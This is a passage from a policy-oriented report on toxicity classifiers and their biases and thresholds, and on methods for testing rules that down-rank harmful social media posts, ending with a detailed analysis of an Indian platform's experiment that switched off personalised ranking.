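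The two browser-extension studies that hid toxic posts used slightly higher thresholds. In the first, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used Detoxify with a threshold of 0.3, which hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that the treated users would have seen. The guidance they cite treats 0.3 as the point where a text becomes suspect and suggests 0.7 for research on harassment. They chose 0.3 because they thought a platform could reasonably adopt it. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used Perspective with a threshold of 0.33, which they interpret as the point where a third of raters would call a post toxic. For half of the treated users, the extension also hid posts that scored above 0.7 for "alienation", an experimental Perspective score for language that presents an opposing person or group as inferior or less than human.

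The thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.33 are not directly comparable because they apply to different classifiers, and even the same classifier can behave very differently in another language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Even Kalra's low threshold would have missed the Hindi version. Before borrowing a threshold from a study, a regulator has to measure its precision and recall on posts from the platform and in the language that the rule will cover.

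A single threshold also doesn't account for differences between readers. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that setting a separate threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% for setting one for each demographic group. This supports letting users adjust the threshold themselves, but user-set thresholds are unlikely to protect people who are drawn to harmful posts.

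### What a toxicity score misses

Perspective and Detoxify score only text. Most posts on the Indian platform were images or videos, so Kalra used software to extract any words in them. A humiliating photograph with a friendly caption would get a low score. Perspective also ignores everything after the first 501 characters, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so it misses any abuse that comes later in a long post.

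Classifiers can miss hostile ideas in polite words, as some of Kalra's examples show. A post declaring that anyone who stays silent when others attack his religion and culture is already dead scored 0.17, below the threshold. A joke that most Indians care more about cheap onions and tomatoes than about religious conquest scored 0.33 and counted as toxic. However, classifiers can also detect hostile ideas expressed without abusive words. Detoxify gives "Women are not as smart as men" a score of 0.63.

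Coded language is harder, because readers need background knowledge to understand it. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed hate expressed through coded messages, especially when aimed at LGBTQIA+ people. The opposite error is flagging posts that repeat hateful words to object to them. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers flagged tweets that only quoted or mentioned hate. Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before it, so an insult gets the same score whether it comes from a friend or a stranger.

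Some content harms only certain viewers. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of YouTube repeatedly showing fertility advertisements to infertile women who had tried to opt out. Raters checking for rudeness would not flag such an advertisement. Kovacs and colleagues propose using content warnings instead of one score for everyone. They combined a large set of film ratings with 137 kinds of warning from a website where visitors vote on whether, for instance, an animal dies in a film. They count a warning as correct if at least 75% of the votes agree.

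A recommender system could use labels like these to account for what each person wants to avoid, but labels on single posts would still miss the "rabbit holes" in the TikTok case.

### Errors against dialects and minority groups

In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces this kind of error to the training data. Jigsaw had already checked that the raters' labels were accurate, but a second audit showed that most comments mentioning race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. Even if every label was correct, the classifier would still learn to treat those words as signs of toxicity, because it had seen too few harmless comments containing them.

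Dialect causes a similar problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a Unitary model trained on Jigsaw's data on 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African-American English tweets and 0.148 for the others. The model flagged a larger share of the tweets in African-American English at every threshold except the extremes, so changing the threshold would not remove the gap. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and used another model to identify the dialects, so some of the difference may reflect what the tweets said rather than their dialect.

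Down-ranking in proportion to the score would not remove the gap either. Under the earlier penalty formula, with k = 0.5, a post with the average African-American score keeps 86% of its engagement score, and one with the average standard-English score keeps 93%. If the two posts had equal engagement scores before the penalty, the first would rank lower after it.

Ghimire also found that a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68, and that changing only "Christian" to "Muslim" raised the score to 0.90. A threshold of 0.7 would flag only the sentence about the Muslim man. A threshold of 0.3 would treat the two alike, but the platform would then hide both, even though either could come from an ordinary news report.

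Both kinds of error can affect the same minority group. In the test of commercial services, classifiers flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including slurs that group members had reclaimed, but missed coded attacks on some of the same groups. A classifier's overall precision and recall don't show this, so a regulator needs the error rates for each group and language.

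### Newer models and the end of Perspective

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have so far been disappointing in published comparisons, though they might be expected to understand context better. When Tonneau and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on their tweets, it achieved high recall only with very low precision. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), smaller models trained specifically to detect toxicity did slightly better than general language models such as GPT-4o, while Perspective did no better than chance.

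Both comparisons used models weaker than today's best, so newer ones may do better. But even a classifier that interpreted context perfectly would make some errors, because people disagree about what counts as hate and no classifier can match conflicting judgements. The annotators who labelled the tweets agreed only moderately on this.

Anyone who relies on Perspective will soon have to switch in any case. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. No single product replaces it, and each of the main candidates has drawbacks:

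- **Detoxify** runs on the user's own computers, so its maker cannot switch it off. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and Hindi is not among them. Because it learned from Jigsaw's data, it also inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and sorts content into 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name.
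- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma**, language models that anyone can download, judge posts by a written policy that the user supplies. A regulator could give them a legal definition, but small changes in the wording may change the results.
- **General language models** can do the same job. Discourse, which makes forum software, advises its customers to move from Perspective to a plug-in that uses them.

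Unannounced changes to a classifier can make comparisons over time misleading. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known set of texts with a later version of the Perspective classifier, about 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number of toxic texts by 49%. If a regulator had used the old version before a rule took effect and the new one afterwards, the platform would have seemed to halve its toxic content even if it had changed nothing.

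A rule should therefore not depend on one product's score. It could instead define the content, specify a fixed set of posts labelled by people, and set the maximum error rates a classifier may have on those posts. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts to help with comparisons after Perspective's shutdown.

### Why evidence about toxicity does not cover other harms

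The laws described earlier cover several kinds of harmful content, but few of these laws use the word "toxic". Some toxic posts also fall into the laws' other categories, and many don't.

| Target | What makes a post count | Why a toxicity score is a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Readers find it rude enough to leave a discussion | It is designed for this, with the errors described above |
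| Hate speech | It attacks people for a characteristic such as race or religion | Much rudeness attacks no such group, and some hatred is polite |
| Self-harm content | It encourages suicide or self-injury | The tone may be gentle and sympathetic |
| Illegal content | It breaks the law of a particular country | The answer may depend on facts outside the post, such as whether an accusation is true |

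Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate Perspective scores for insults, threats, profanity, sexually explicit language and attacks on identity, but none for self-harm or illegality. The identity-attack score comes closest to measuring hate speech, but the match is poor. Tonneau and colleagues found that 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of hate scores were offensive but not hateful. Research that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that Perspective's toxicity score never exceeded an F1 of 0.33 against human judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress.

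The effects of a rule may not carry over either, even with a perfect classifier. In the first browser-extension study, hiding toxic content removed about one item in 14. Hiding every hateful tweet in the sample that Tonneau and colleagues labelled would remove about one in 345. A platform that lost engagement in the first case might therefore lose very little in the second.

People also respond to these posts differently. They tend to reply to insults, but may watch a series of sad videos without replying to any. An experiment with toxic posts can therefore help predict the effects of a rule against bullying, but it is of little use for rules on videos about weight loss or self-harm, most of which would have counted as harmless in that experiment.

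## Choosing a way to test a rule before adopting it

A regulator who has decided which posts count as harmful still has to predict what a rule against them would do. Five methods can help, and they differ mainly in how much of the setting is real. A platform experiment changes a real recommender system for real users. Automated test accounts imitate users on a real recommender system, while a simulation imitates both the users and the system. Tests with fewer real parts are usually cheaper and safer, but their results depend more on the researchers' assumptions.

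### Reweighting past logs

A platform's logs record which posts it showed, to whom, and what those users did next. Analysts can use them to estimate how users would have responded to a different ranking, without showing anything new to anyone. They count a logged event more heavily if the new ranking would have produced it more often than the old one did. The standard formula, called inverse-propensity scoring, is:

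Estimated reward = average of (reward × new probability ÷ old probability)

The reward can be any logged response, such as a click, a reply or a minute of viewing. The two probabilities are the chances that the new and old rankings would show that post in that situation.

Suppose a platform fills one slot in the feed with a toxic post 80% of the time and a harmless post 20% of the time, and a proposed rule would reverse these shares. The logs cover 1,000 visits.

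| | Toxic post | Harmless post |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 800 | 200 |
| Clicks | 80 | 12 |
| Weight | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 |
| Weighted clicks | 20 | 48 |

The old ranking brought 92 clicks, and the estimate for the new one is 68, a fall of 26%.

The method becomes unreliable when the new rule favours posts that the old system almost never showed. If the harmless post had appeared only once in the 1,000 visits, its weight would be 0.8 ÷ 0.001 = 800. The estimate would then be about 820 clicks if that one user clicked and about 20 if they didn't, while the true figure is 68.

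On a large platform, the estimates can be impossibly high. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that shows one advertisement 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random from a million others. Over a million showings, about 10,000 go to the others, few of which appear more than once. If people click 1% of the time, about 100 advertisements will have received a click on their only showing. Each had a one in 100 million chance of being picked for any given showing, so its click gets a weight of 100 million when analysts evaluate a rule that would always show it. Dividing by the million showings gives a predicted click rate of 10,000%. Analysts can cap the weights, but the choice of cap then largely determines which new options look better than the existing system.

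Posts that the old system never showed cause a different error. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three items, which have six possible orders. If the old system always used one order and the new one would use it only 10% of the time, the logs contain no data on the orders the new system would use the other 90% of the time. The formula counts the reward from those orders as zero, so the estimate is too low. This matters in practice because large platforms often avoid randomness in ranking, which they regard as inefficient and risky. A platform that tested a down-ranking rule this way could overstate the engagement it would lose.

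Two methods partly solve this problem. Tanaka and colleagues replace the probability of showing an item with the probability that a user clicks it, since people sometimes click on items far down a fixed list. This works only if what a user does after clicking doesn't depend on the other items in the list. *Inverse Propensity Score based offline estimator for deterministic ranking lists* (2022) instead models how likely users are to look at each position. Its estimates correlated strongly with live test results but had a constant bias, so they are safer for choosing between two rules than for forecasting how much either would reduce engagement.

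The quality of the logs also matters more than their size. In a simulation in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), 1,000 records from a system that concentrated on promising items were as informative as 100,000 from one that chose evenly among 10,000 items. The new ranking in that simulation also favoured promising items. The result may not hold for a rule against toxic posts, which may raise posts that the old system rarely showed.

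Only the platform, or someone who can obtain its logs and probabilities, can use this method. Even good logs come from people using the old feed, so they can't show whether users would open the app less often after a month with the new one.

### Experiments run with the platform

An experiment on the platform itself can show how a rule affects users over time, because it follows randomly chosen users through weeks of the changed feed. It also reaches people who use only the phone app and people who would never volunteer for research. The Indian platform that Kalra worked with had about 200 million users, and 8 million of them took part in the experiment.

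Such experiments give the strongest evidence about cause and effect. But they are rare and depend on the platform's discretion, as Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) note in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. The company can refuse a question, and outsiders often can't check how it collected the data. Kohlbrenner, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) report in *Rally and WebScience* that Social Science One, a scheme Facebook launched in 2018 to help academics study elections and democracy, suffered long delays, and that errors eventually forced the company to reissue its data.

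The most informative trial of a down-ranking rule would show fewer toxic posts to randomly chosen users and change nothing else. Kalra's partner platform ruled this out because it feared seeming partisan. Platforms also have a financial reason to avoid such trials, since a successful one could strengthen the case for a rule that lowers engagement.

The death of Chase Nasca, who was reportedly in TikTok's control group, suggests there may also be a legal reason. A platform that randomised exposure to toxic posts would have a list of people to whom it had knowingly shown more of them. It might be hard to explain in court that these people, the control group, were only getting the feed they had always had.

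Kalra therefore had to randomise personalisation, which changes nearly every post in the feed. If users then spend less time on the platform, they may miss seeing toxic posts, or they may be bored by the random posts that replaced the rest of their feed. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to fit a structural model to the data, which is a set of equations describing the choices of users and the platform.

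### Browser-extension experiments

Researchers can change real feeds without a platform's permission by asking volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can alter web pages. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how this works on X:

1. The user opens the feed, and the browser requests a batch of about 35 posts.
2. The extension intercepts X's reply before the page displays it and passes the posts to a classifier, often on the researchers' server.
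3. The classifier scores each post.
4. The extension hands the page a reordered batch, which the page displays as if it had come straight from X.

The extension can down-rank a post by holding it back until the user has scrolled, say, 100 posts further, or filter it by removing it from the feed. Volunteers in the control group install the same extension but still see posts in X's order.

Scoring posts takes time. In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues with 1,256 X users, the feed took about three seconds longer to appear, though only 24 participants mentioned the delay afterwards. Later batches load in the background while people scroll, so the wait occurs mainly at the start of a visit. The control group needs the same delay. Otherwise, people might use the altered feed less simply because it was slow. Stray and colleagues, for example, made everyone wait exactly half a second.

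The extension has access only to posts the platform has already selected, not the much larger pool of candidates, so it is better at moving posts down than up. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), the extension moved about ten times as many hostile political posts down for one group as it moved up for another. Its limited access also means an extension can't fully imitate a rule that changes how the platform picks its candidates.

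Extensions of this kind also work only in a web browser, usually on a computer. Stray and colleagues accepted only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop. A participant at that minimum would see the ordinary feed the other 70% of the time, so if the extension halved toxic posts on the desktop, their total exposure would fall by only about 15%. A platform-wide rule would also cover the phone, so its effects could be larger than those in the experiment.

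Relying on volunteers also limits these tests, because many people find such an extension invasive. In the same experiment, 17,095 people installed it, but only 9,386 kept it for a week. If one version of the feed had caused more people to remove the extension than another did, the remaining groups would no longer have been comparable.

Small samples also contain few of the people who see the most harmful content. Piccardi and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of users saw 80% of the fake news on Twitter during the 2016 American election. If toxic posts were equally concentrated, a sample of 1,256 would include about 13 of the users who see most of them. Because the participants' friends keep their ordinary feeds, the method also misses effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes.

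### Automated test accounts

An automated test account is a scripted account that imitates a user so that researchers can record what the platform recommends to it. Researchers or regulators can run thousands of these accounts without the platform's help and give each one any history, including histories too rare or too harmful to arrange with volunteers.

For years, researchers used bot accounts to study whether YouTube pushes people towards extreme politics. Bots that clicked on every recommendation received politically biased videos. But this doesn't show that the recommender system caused the bias in people's viewing, because they might have found equally biased videos on their own.

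Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built the missing comparison from the browsing records of real Americans. They chose 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, 32 from people who watched centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three each followed a simple rule for 60 videos:

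- watch the first video in the sidebar
- watch a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar
- watch a random video from the top 15 on the homepage

On average, the three bots that followed recommendations watched less-partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with a long far-right history.

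This supports the view that feeds mostly reflect what users already want, at least for political videos on YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019. However, the person whose viewing the bot copied had probably found some of the 60 videos through recommendations. The comparison is therefore between viewing shaped by both a person's choices and recommendations, and a bot's viewing shaped by recommendations alone. It doesn't show what people would watch if YouTube made no recommendations.

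Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026), in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, used test accounts to study down-ranking itself. They wanted to know whether an account that is steered away from harmful videos also gets fewer of them recommended later. They ran 18 conditions with 1,000 accounts each, one for every combination of:

- down-ranking, replacement or no change to the recommendations
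- a history of about 100 videos of which 0%, 25% or 50% were harmful
- recommendations on YouTube's homepage or in its "Up Next" list

Each account went through 30 rounds. In each round, a classifier read the titles and descriptions of the recommended videos and estimated the probability that each contained hate or harassment, sexual harm, or physical harm such as self-injury and dangerous challenges. Down-ranking sorted the videos from least to most likely to be harmful. Replacement swapped videos with a probability above 0.8 for random harmless ones. The software then picked one video at random for the account to watch, with each position 10% less likely to be chosen than the one above it. YouTube could use that choice when it made its next recommendations.

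In each round, the researchers measured the harmful share of YouTube's original homepage recommendations, before altering the list. The table gives the change in this share between the start and round 30, in percentage points.

| Harmful videos in the account's history | No change | Replacement | Down-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | +2.3 | +0.8 |
| 25% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 50% | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

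Even accounts that had watched nothing harmful began to get more harmful recommendations, and down-ranking prevented about two-thirds of that increase. Across all three watch histories, harmful videos made up 8.5% of homepage recommendations in round 30 with no change, 8.1% with replacement and 7.0% with down-ranking.

In the Up Next list, where harmful videos were rare, neither treatment significantly altered the change in their share from start to finish. Over all 30 rounds, though, down-ranking reduced the harmful share by 22–25% in Up Next and by 13–16% on the homepage. Replacement reduced it by 5–13% in Up Next and by 4–6% on the homepage, but the Up Next reduction was not statistically significant for accounts with a clean history. Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on the change in any of the three kinds of harm taken separately.

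Down-ranking's better result is surprising, since replacement removes every video that the classifier flags. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak suggest that the random substitutes confused the recommender system. But the two treatments also differed in strength. Replacement left a video with a score of 0.7 where it was, while down-ranking moved it below everything with a lower score. Down-ranking also discarded YouTube's order completely, which is much stricter than subtracting a penalty from an engagement score. The result is therefore weak evidence for choosing down-ranking over filtering in a rule. The classifier's errors add some doubt, because it wrongly flagged 22 of 280 harmless videos in testing.

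Scripted accounts can't show how people would react to down-ranking. The accounts in this study chose videos only by their position in the list, so moving a harmful video down always made them less likely to watch it. A person who wants such videos may scroll down to find them, search for them or go to another platform. The accounts also completed all 30 rounds however dull the list became, so the study can't measure how much engagement YouTube would lose by down-ranking.

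Morosini and colleagues tried to make test accounts more lifelike by using a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to control them. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting at the presidential election of November 2024. Each account had one of 14 personalities, which the researchers built from census data and a survey of political attitudes. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The personalised feed showed these accounts a larger share of toxic posts than the chronological feed did, although the two feeds also drew on different pools of posts.

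Because 80 accounts shared each personality, the researchers could also keep the personality fixed and vary only the age, gender or location that X could see or infer. On average, this made little difference to what X showed, but it made a larger difference for some personalities. A regulator could use the same design to check whether a platform protects accounts that it classifies as belonging to teenagers.

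The model's choices still differed from those of ordinary users. The researchers told it to engage with at least one post in every five so that X would have enough information to personalise the feed, but real people engage with far fewer of the posts they see.

### Simulated populations of language-model agents

In a simulation, researchers replace the platform as well. They build a small imitation of a social network and fill it with agents, each a language model instructed to behave like a particular user. Anyone with enough computing power can compare several rules this way without showing harmful posts to real users.

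Huang and colleagues designed their simulator, PolicySim, to test rules before platforms adopt them. Each agent has a profile drawn from a real user's posts, a memory of earlier rounds and a list of possible actions, such as posting, replying, liking and unfollowing. The simulated platform can control which posts each agent sees, or set the probability that a given agent's posts reach others. In one test, a fifth of the agents began by posting misinformation. Software that adjusted these probabilities after each round reduced the measured share of misinformation to 24%, compared with 40% without intervention.

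Such a figure is useful only if the agents behave like people. PolicySim's agents, which Huang and colleagues trained on Twitter data from 2020, chose the same kind of action as the real user 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the same model without this training and 36.1% for random choice. Mistakes about individuals may cancel out over a large population, so a regulator would care more about whether the population as a whole behaves realistically. The evidence that it does is weak. Huang and colleagues gave the agents news about abortion law and found that their average opinion moved as expected, but did not compare the result with measured public opinion.

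Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, made a more demanding comparison. They showed 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real tweets, 20 times each, and added two or four news posts to some of the feeds. They compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which people received more news recommendations on YouTube.

| | Agents, two news posts | Agents, four news posts | People on YouTube |
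|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in news share of the feed (percentage points) | 4.93 | 9.86 | 11.99 |
| Increase in news share of engagement or viewing (percentage points) | 6.55 | 10.98 | 16.29 |
| Second row ÷ first row | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.36 |

The ratios are close, which is encouraging, but some of the agreement may be luck because the people watched videos, while the agents liked, reposted and commented on tweets or followed their authors.

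The effect of a post's position matters most for a down-ranking rule, and this comparison didn't test it. When the researchers moved the two news posts to the top of the feed, agents engaged with news about seven times as often as when the posts were in random places. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas an agent receives all 40 posts as one long text. Language models tend to use some parts of a long text more than others. In the unaltered feeds, 70% of the agents' engagement went to the first three posts. Li, Wertz and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the size of this effect, because a regulator who did might expect far too much from moving toxic posts a few places down.

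Other comparisons with real data give mixed results. *LLMs are Introvert* (2025) compared agents with records of three real events on social media. The agents matched users with F1 scores of 0.63 for stance and 0.61 for emotion, but the agents' opinions became less varied over time than those of real users. This loss of variety is a serious weakness for studying toxic posts if a small, unusual minority writes and reads many of them.

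*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis" in the field, because many researchers check only whether agents' posts look plausible. A simulated network can produce realistic conversations even when its overall patterns are wrong, according to *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025). In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tested imitations of X users in English and German and concluded that researchers should measure realism in the setting where they fitted the model. An agent trained on American Twitter would therefore need new tests before anyone used it to predict a rule's effects in India.

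Most of these simulations used small or old language models, and today's best models may imitate people better. Researchers could test this by publishing a simulation's predictions before an experiment with real users begins, as Li, Wertz and colleagues propose.

### Matching the method to the question

A regulator can use cheaper methods, such as test accounts and simulations, to narrow the choice of rules, then test the few that remain in experiments with people. Test accounts and simulations can't replace those experiments for estimating how much engagement a platform will lose, because researchers assume the artificial users' willingness to stay or generate it with a language model.

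| Method | Users | Recommender system | Who can run it | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting past logs | Real, but recorded under the old feed | The old one | The platform, or someone with its logs | How would users respond at first to a ranking that resembles the old one? |
| Experiment with the platform | Real and typical | Real, with the change built in | The platform | How does a change that the platform agrees to test affect exposure and engagement? |
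| Browser-extension experiment | Real volunteers, on computers | Real, with its output altered | Independent researchers | How do people react when toxic posts are hidden or moved down? |
| Automated test accounts | Imitations | Real | Researchers and regulators | What does the platform recommend to an account with a given history and behaviour? |
| Simulated agents | Imitations | An imitation | Anyone with the computing power | Which of several designs is worth testing on people? |

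## Measuring what happens when personalised ranking is switched off

The largest experiment on switching off personalised ranking took place in 2023 on an Indian platform Kalra calls by the pseudonym TipTop. TipTop resembles TikTok and grew quickly after India banned TikTok in 2020. It opens on a feed of text, image and video posts, mostly by influencers, and users share the ones they like through WhatsApp. Religion is the most popular genre and politics the least popular, but many political posts are harmful, and most of the toxic ones attack India's Muslim minority.

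Kalra randomly assigned 1% of TipTop's users, about 2 million people, to a feed without personalisation. Another 3%, about 6 million, kept the ordinary feed as a control group. The experiment did not need volunteers, because users accept such tests when they agree to the platform's terms. Participants did not know they were taking part.

The analysis covers far fewer people, 231,814 in all, with 63,041 given the new feed and 168,773 in the control group. All of them used TipTop in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. Only about 5% of the users in the experiment were that active, so the results describe TipTop's regular users. The new feed ran from 10 February to the end of 2023, but the published results cover only the first month, so they can't show whether people later got used to the feed or gave up on it.

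### How the random feed worked

TipTop's recommender system represents each user and each post by a list of numbers, called a vector. To score a post for a user, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products. Suppose the first number stood for devotion and the second for political anger. For a user with the vector (0.2, 0.9), a purely devotional post (1, 0) would score 0.2 and a purely angry post (0, 1) would score 0.9, so the angry post would come first. The numbers TipTop actually uses have no such plain meaning, because the system learns whichever ones best predict engagement.

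For the 2 million users, the platform replaced the learned user vector every day with a random one drawn from a region around the control group's average. If the user in the example were given the vector (0.6, 0.3), the devotional post would rank first.

The system still ranked posts, but for an imaginary user with fairly average tastes, so the resulting feed wasn't quite the random draw from all posts in the user's language that Kalra describes. If it had been random, every group of users would have seen about the same share of toxic posts. Instead, toxic posts made up 6.1% of views among the users whose feeds had been least toxic in December and 7.8% among those whose feeds had been most toxic.

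The posts in the random feed were also less popular, with 58% fewer views on average than the posts the control group saw. Some engagement may therefore have been lost because the posts were duller rather than because they were not personalised. A feed that showed everyone the same popular posts might lose less engagement.

### Exposure and use after one month

| Average per user, first month | Ordinary feed | Random feed | Change |
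|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the platform | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Logins | 21.6 | 20.3 | −6% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Toxic shares per toxic view | 0.040 | 0.047 | +18% |

People with the random feed opened the app almost as often, but they viewed fewer posts and spent about a quarter less time on the platform for each post they viewed. The estimate for time is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 20% to a fall of 52%, compared with 13% to 16% for posts viewed.

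Slightly more people left the platform altogether in the group whose personalised ranking was switched off, 3.6% compared with 3.0% in the control group. Kalra counts them as having viewed and shared nothing, so their departure doesn't distort the totals. Her bounds on how far unequal departures could bias the estimates are wide, although she calls them tight. For the users who had seen the most toxic posts, the bounds on the change in posts viewed are −80 and −1,904, but similar users in the control group viewed only 329 posts.

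The 27% fall in toxic exposure could have come from a smaller share of toxic posts in the feed or from people viewing fewer posts overall. In an abstract posted in March 2025, Kalra attributes it mainly to lower use by people more interested in toxic posts. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), which announces a talk by Kalra, repeats this explanation. But the averages in the table suggest that the two causes mattered equally. The number of posts viewed fell by 14%, and the toxic share of those views also fell by 14%, from 7.6% to 6.5%. Each fall left about 0.856 of the original figure, and multiplying 0.856 by itself gives about 0.73, a fall of 27%.

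A regulator should care whether users see fewer toxic posts because the feed has changed, which is a gain on that platform, or because they've closed the app, in which case they may be seeing similar posts elsewhere. In a later survey, the heaviest viewers of toxic posts did report spending more time on other apps.

### Heavy and light viewers of toxic posts

The average combines opposite effects on different users. Kalra divided users into five equal groups by how much of their feed was toxic in December, before the experiment.

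| Toxic share of the feed in December | Toxic posts viewed, ordinary feed | Change in toxic posts viewed | Change in all posts viewed | Change in toxic posts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 9.6 | +3.4 (+35%) | 0%* | +3%* |
| Second | 15.0 | +0.7 (+5%) | −6% | −9%* |
| Middle | 21.2 | −5.0 (−24%) | −17% | −16% |
| Fourth | 28.0 | −9.3 (−33%) | −14% | −27% |
| Highest fifth | 37.6 | −18.6 (−49%) | −23% | −34% |

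\* Not statistically significant.

The random feed moved everyone's exposure to toxic posts closer to the average. Users who had seen the most now saw half as many, while those who had seen few saw about three more a month. Judging by users' past behaviour, most of the reduction therefore went to people who wanted such posts, while some who didn't want them saw more.

Among the heaviest viewers, the change in the feed reduced exposure to toxic posts more than the drop in use did. They viewed 23% fewer posts, and the toxic share of the posts they viewed fell by 34%.

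The lightest viewers shared no more toxic posts than before, even though they saw 35% more of them. This is some of the best evidence in the experiment that seeing toxic posts doesn't lead people to share them, at least within a month.

Kalra also concludes that the lightest viewers didn't use the platform less, but this is true only of the number of posts they viewed. Their time on the platform fell by 25% and the number of posts they shared by 21%, so they too seem to have found the random feed worse. Kalra suggests that they kept using the platform because they come for greetings to forward on WhatsApp and can't get these in the same form on other Indian platforms, while people who like angry political posts can find them elsewhere.

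### Why toxic sharing fell less than toxic viewing

If people always shared the same fraction of the toxic posts they saw, a 27% fall in viewing would have brought a 27% fall in sharing. Sharing fell by only 20%, about 0.73% for each 1% fall in viewing. (The much lower elasticity of sharing that Kalra reports, 0.16, comes from her structural model.)

To explain the gap, Kalra writes the number of toxic posts shared as a product of three factors:

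Toxic posts shared = exposure × posts shared × behaviour

Exposure here is the proportion of toxic posts among those a user views. The number of posts a user shares, toxic or not, measures disengagement, because people who use the platform less also share less. Behaviour is the proportion of toxic posts among those a user shares, divided by the proportion among those they view. This ratio is above 1 if the user picks out toxic posts to share and below 1 if the user tends to avoid sharing them.

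Kalra illustrates this with an imaginary user. With the ordinary feed, she views 15 posts in a day, 5 of them toxic, and shares 2 toxic posts and 7 others. With the random feed, she views 9 posts, 2 of them toxic, and shares 1 toxic post and 3 others. The last column of the table shows the results of the same formula for the averages from the real experiment.

| Factor | Ordinary feed | Random feed | Multiplied by | In the experiment, multiplied by |
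|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 5/15 = 0.33 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Posts shared | 9 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Behaviour | (2/9) ÷ (5/15) = 0.67 | (1/4) ÷ (2/9) = 1.13 | 1.69 | 1.44 |
| Toxic posts shared | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The imaginary user views 60% fewer toxic posts but shares only 50% fewer, because she now shares half of those she sees, up from two in five. The first two factors also reduced toxic sharing in the experiment, and the third partly offset them. Kalra reports that exposure contributed most to the fall. Judged by the averages, however, disengagement was a much larger factor than exposure, since people shared 35% fewer posts of all kinds, while the proportion of toxic posts among those they viewed fell by 14%.

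Kalra interprets the rise in the behaviour factor as a sign that people sought out the toxic posts they no longer received. The evidence for this is weak because, although people did search more, searches led to only 0.01% of the posts they viewed and 0.004% of those they shared.

Toxic posts made up more of what users shared with the random feed, mainly because they shared less of everything else. Users with the random feed shared 5.7% of all the posts they viewed, compared with 7.5% for users with the ordinary feed, perhaps because the random posts suited them less or were less popular. The sharing rate for toxic posts rose slightly, from 2.5% with the ordinary feed to 2.8% with the random one.

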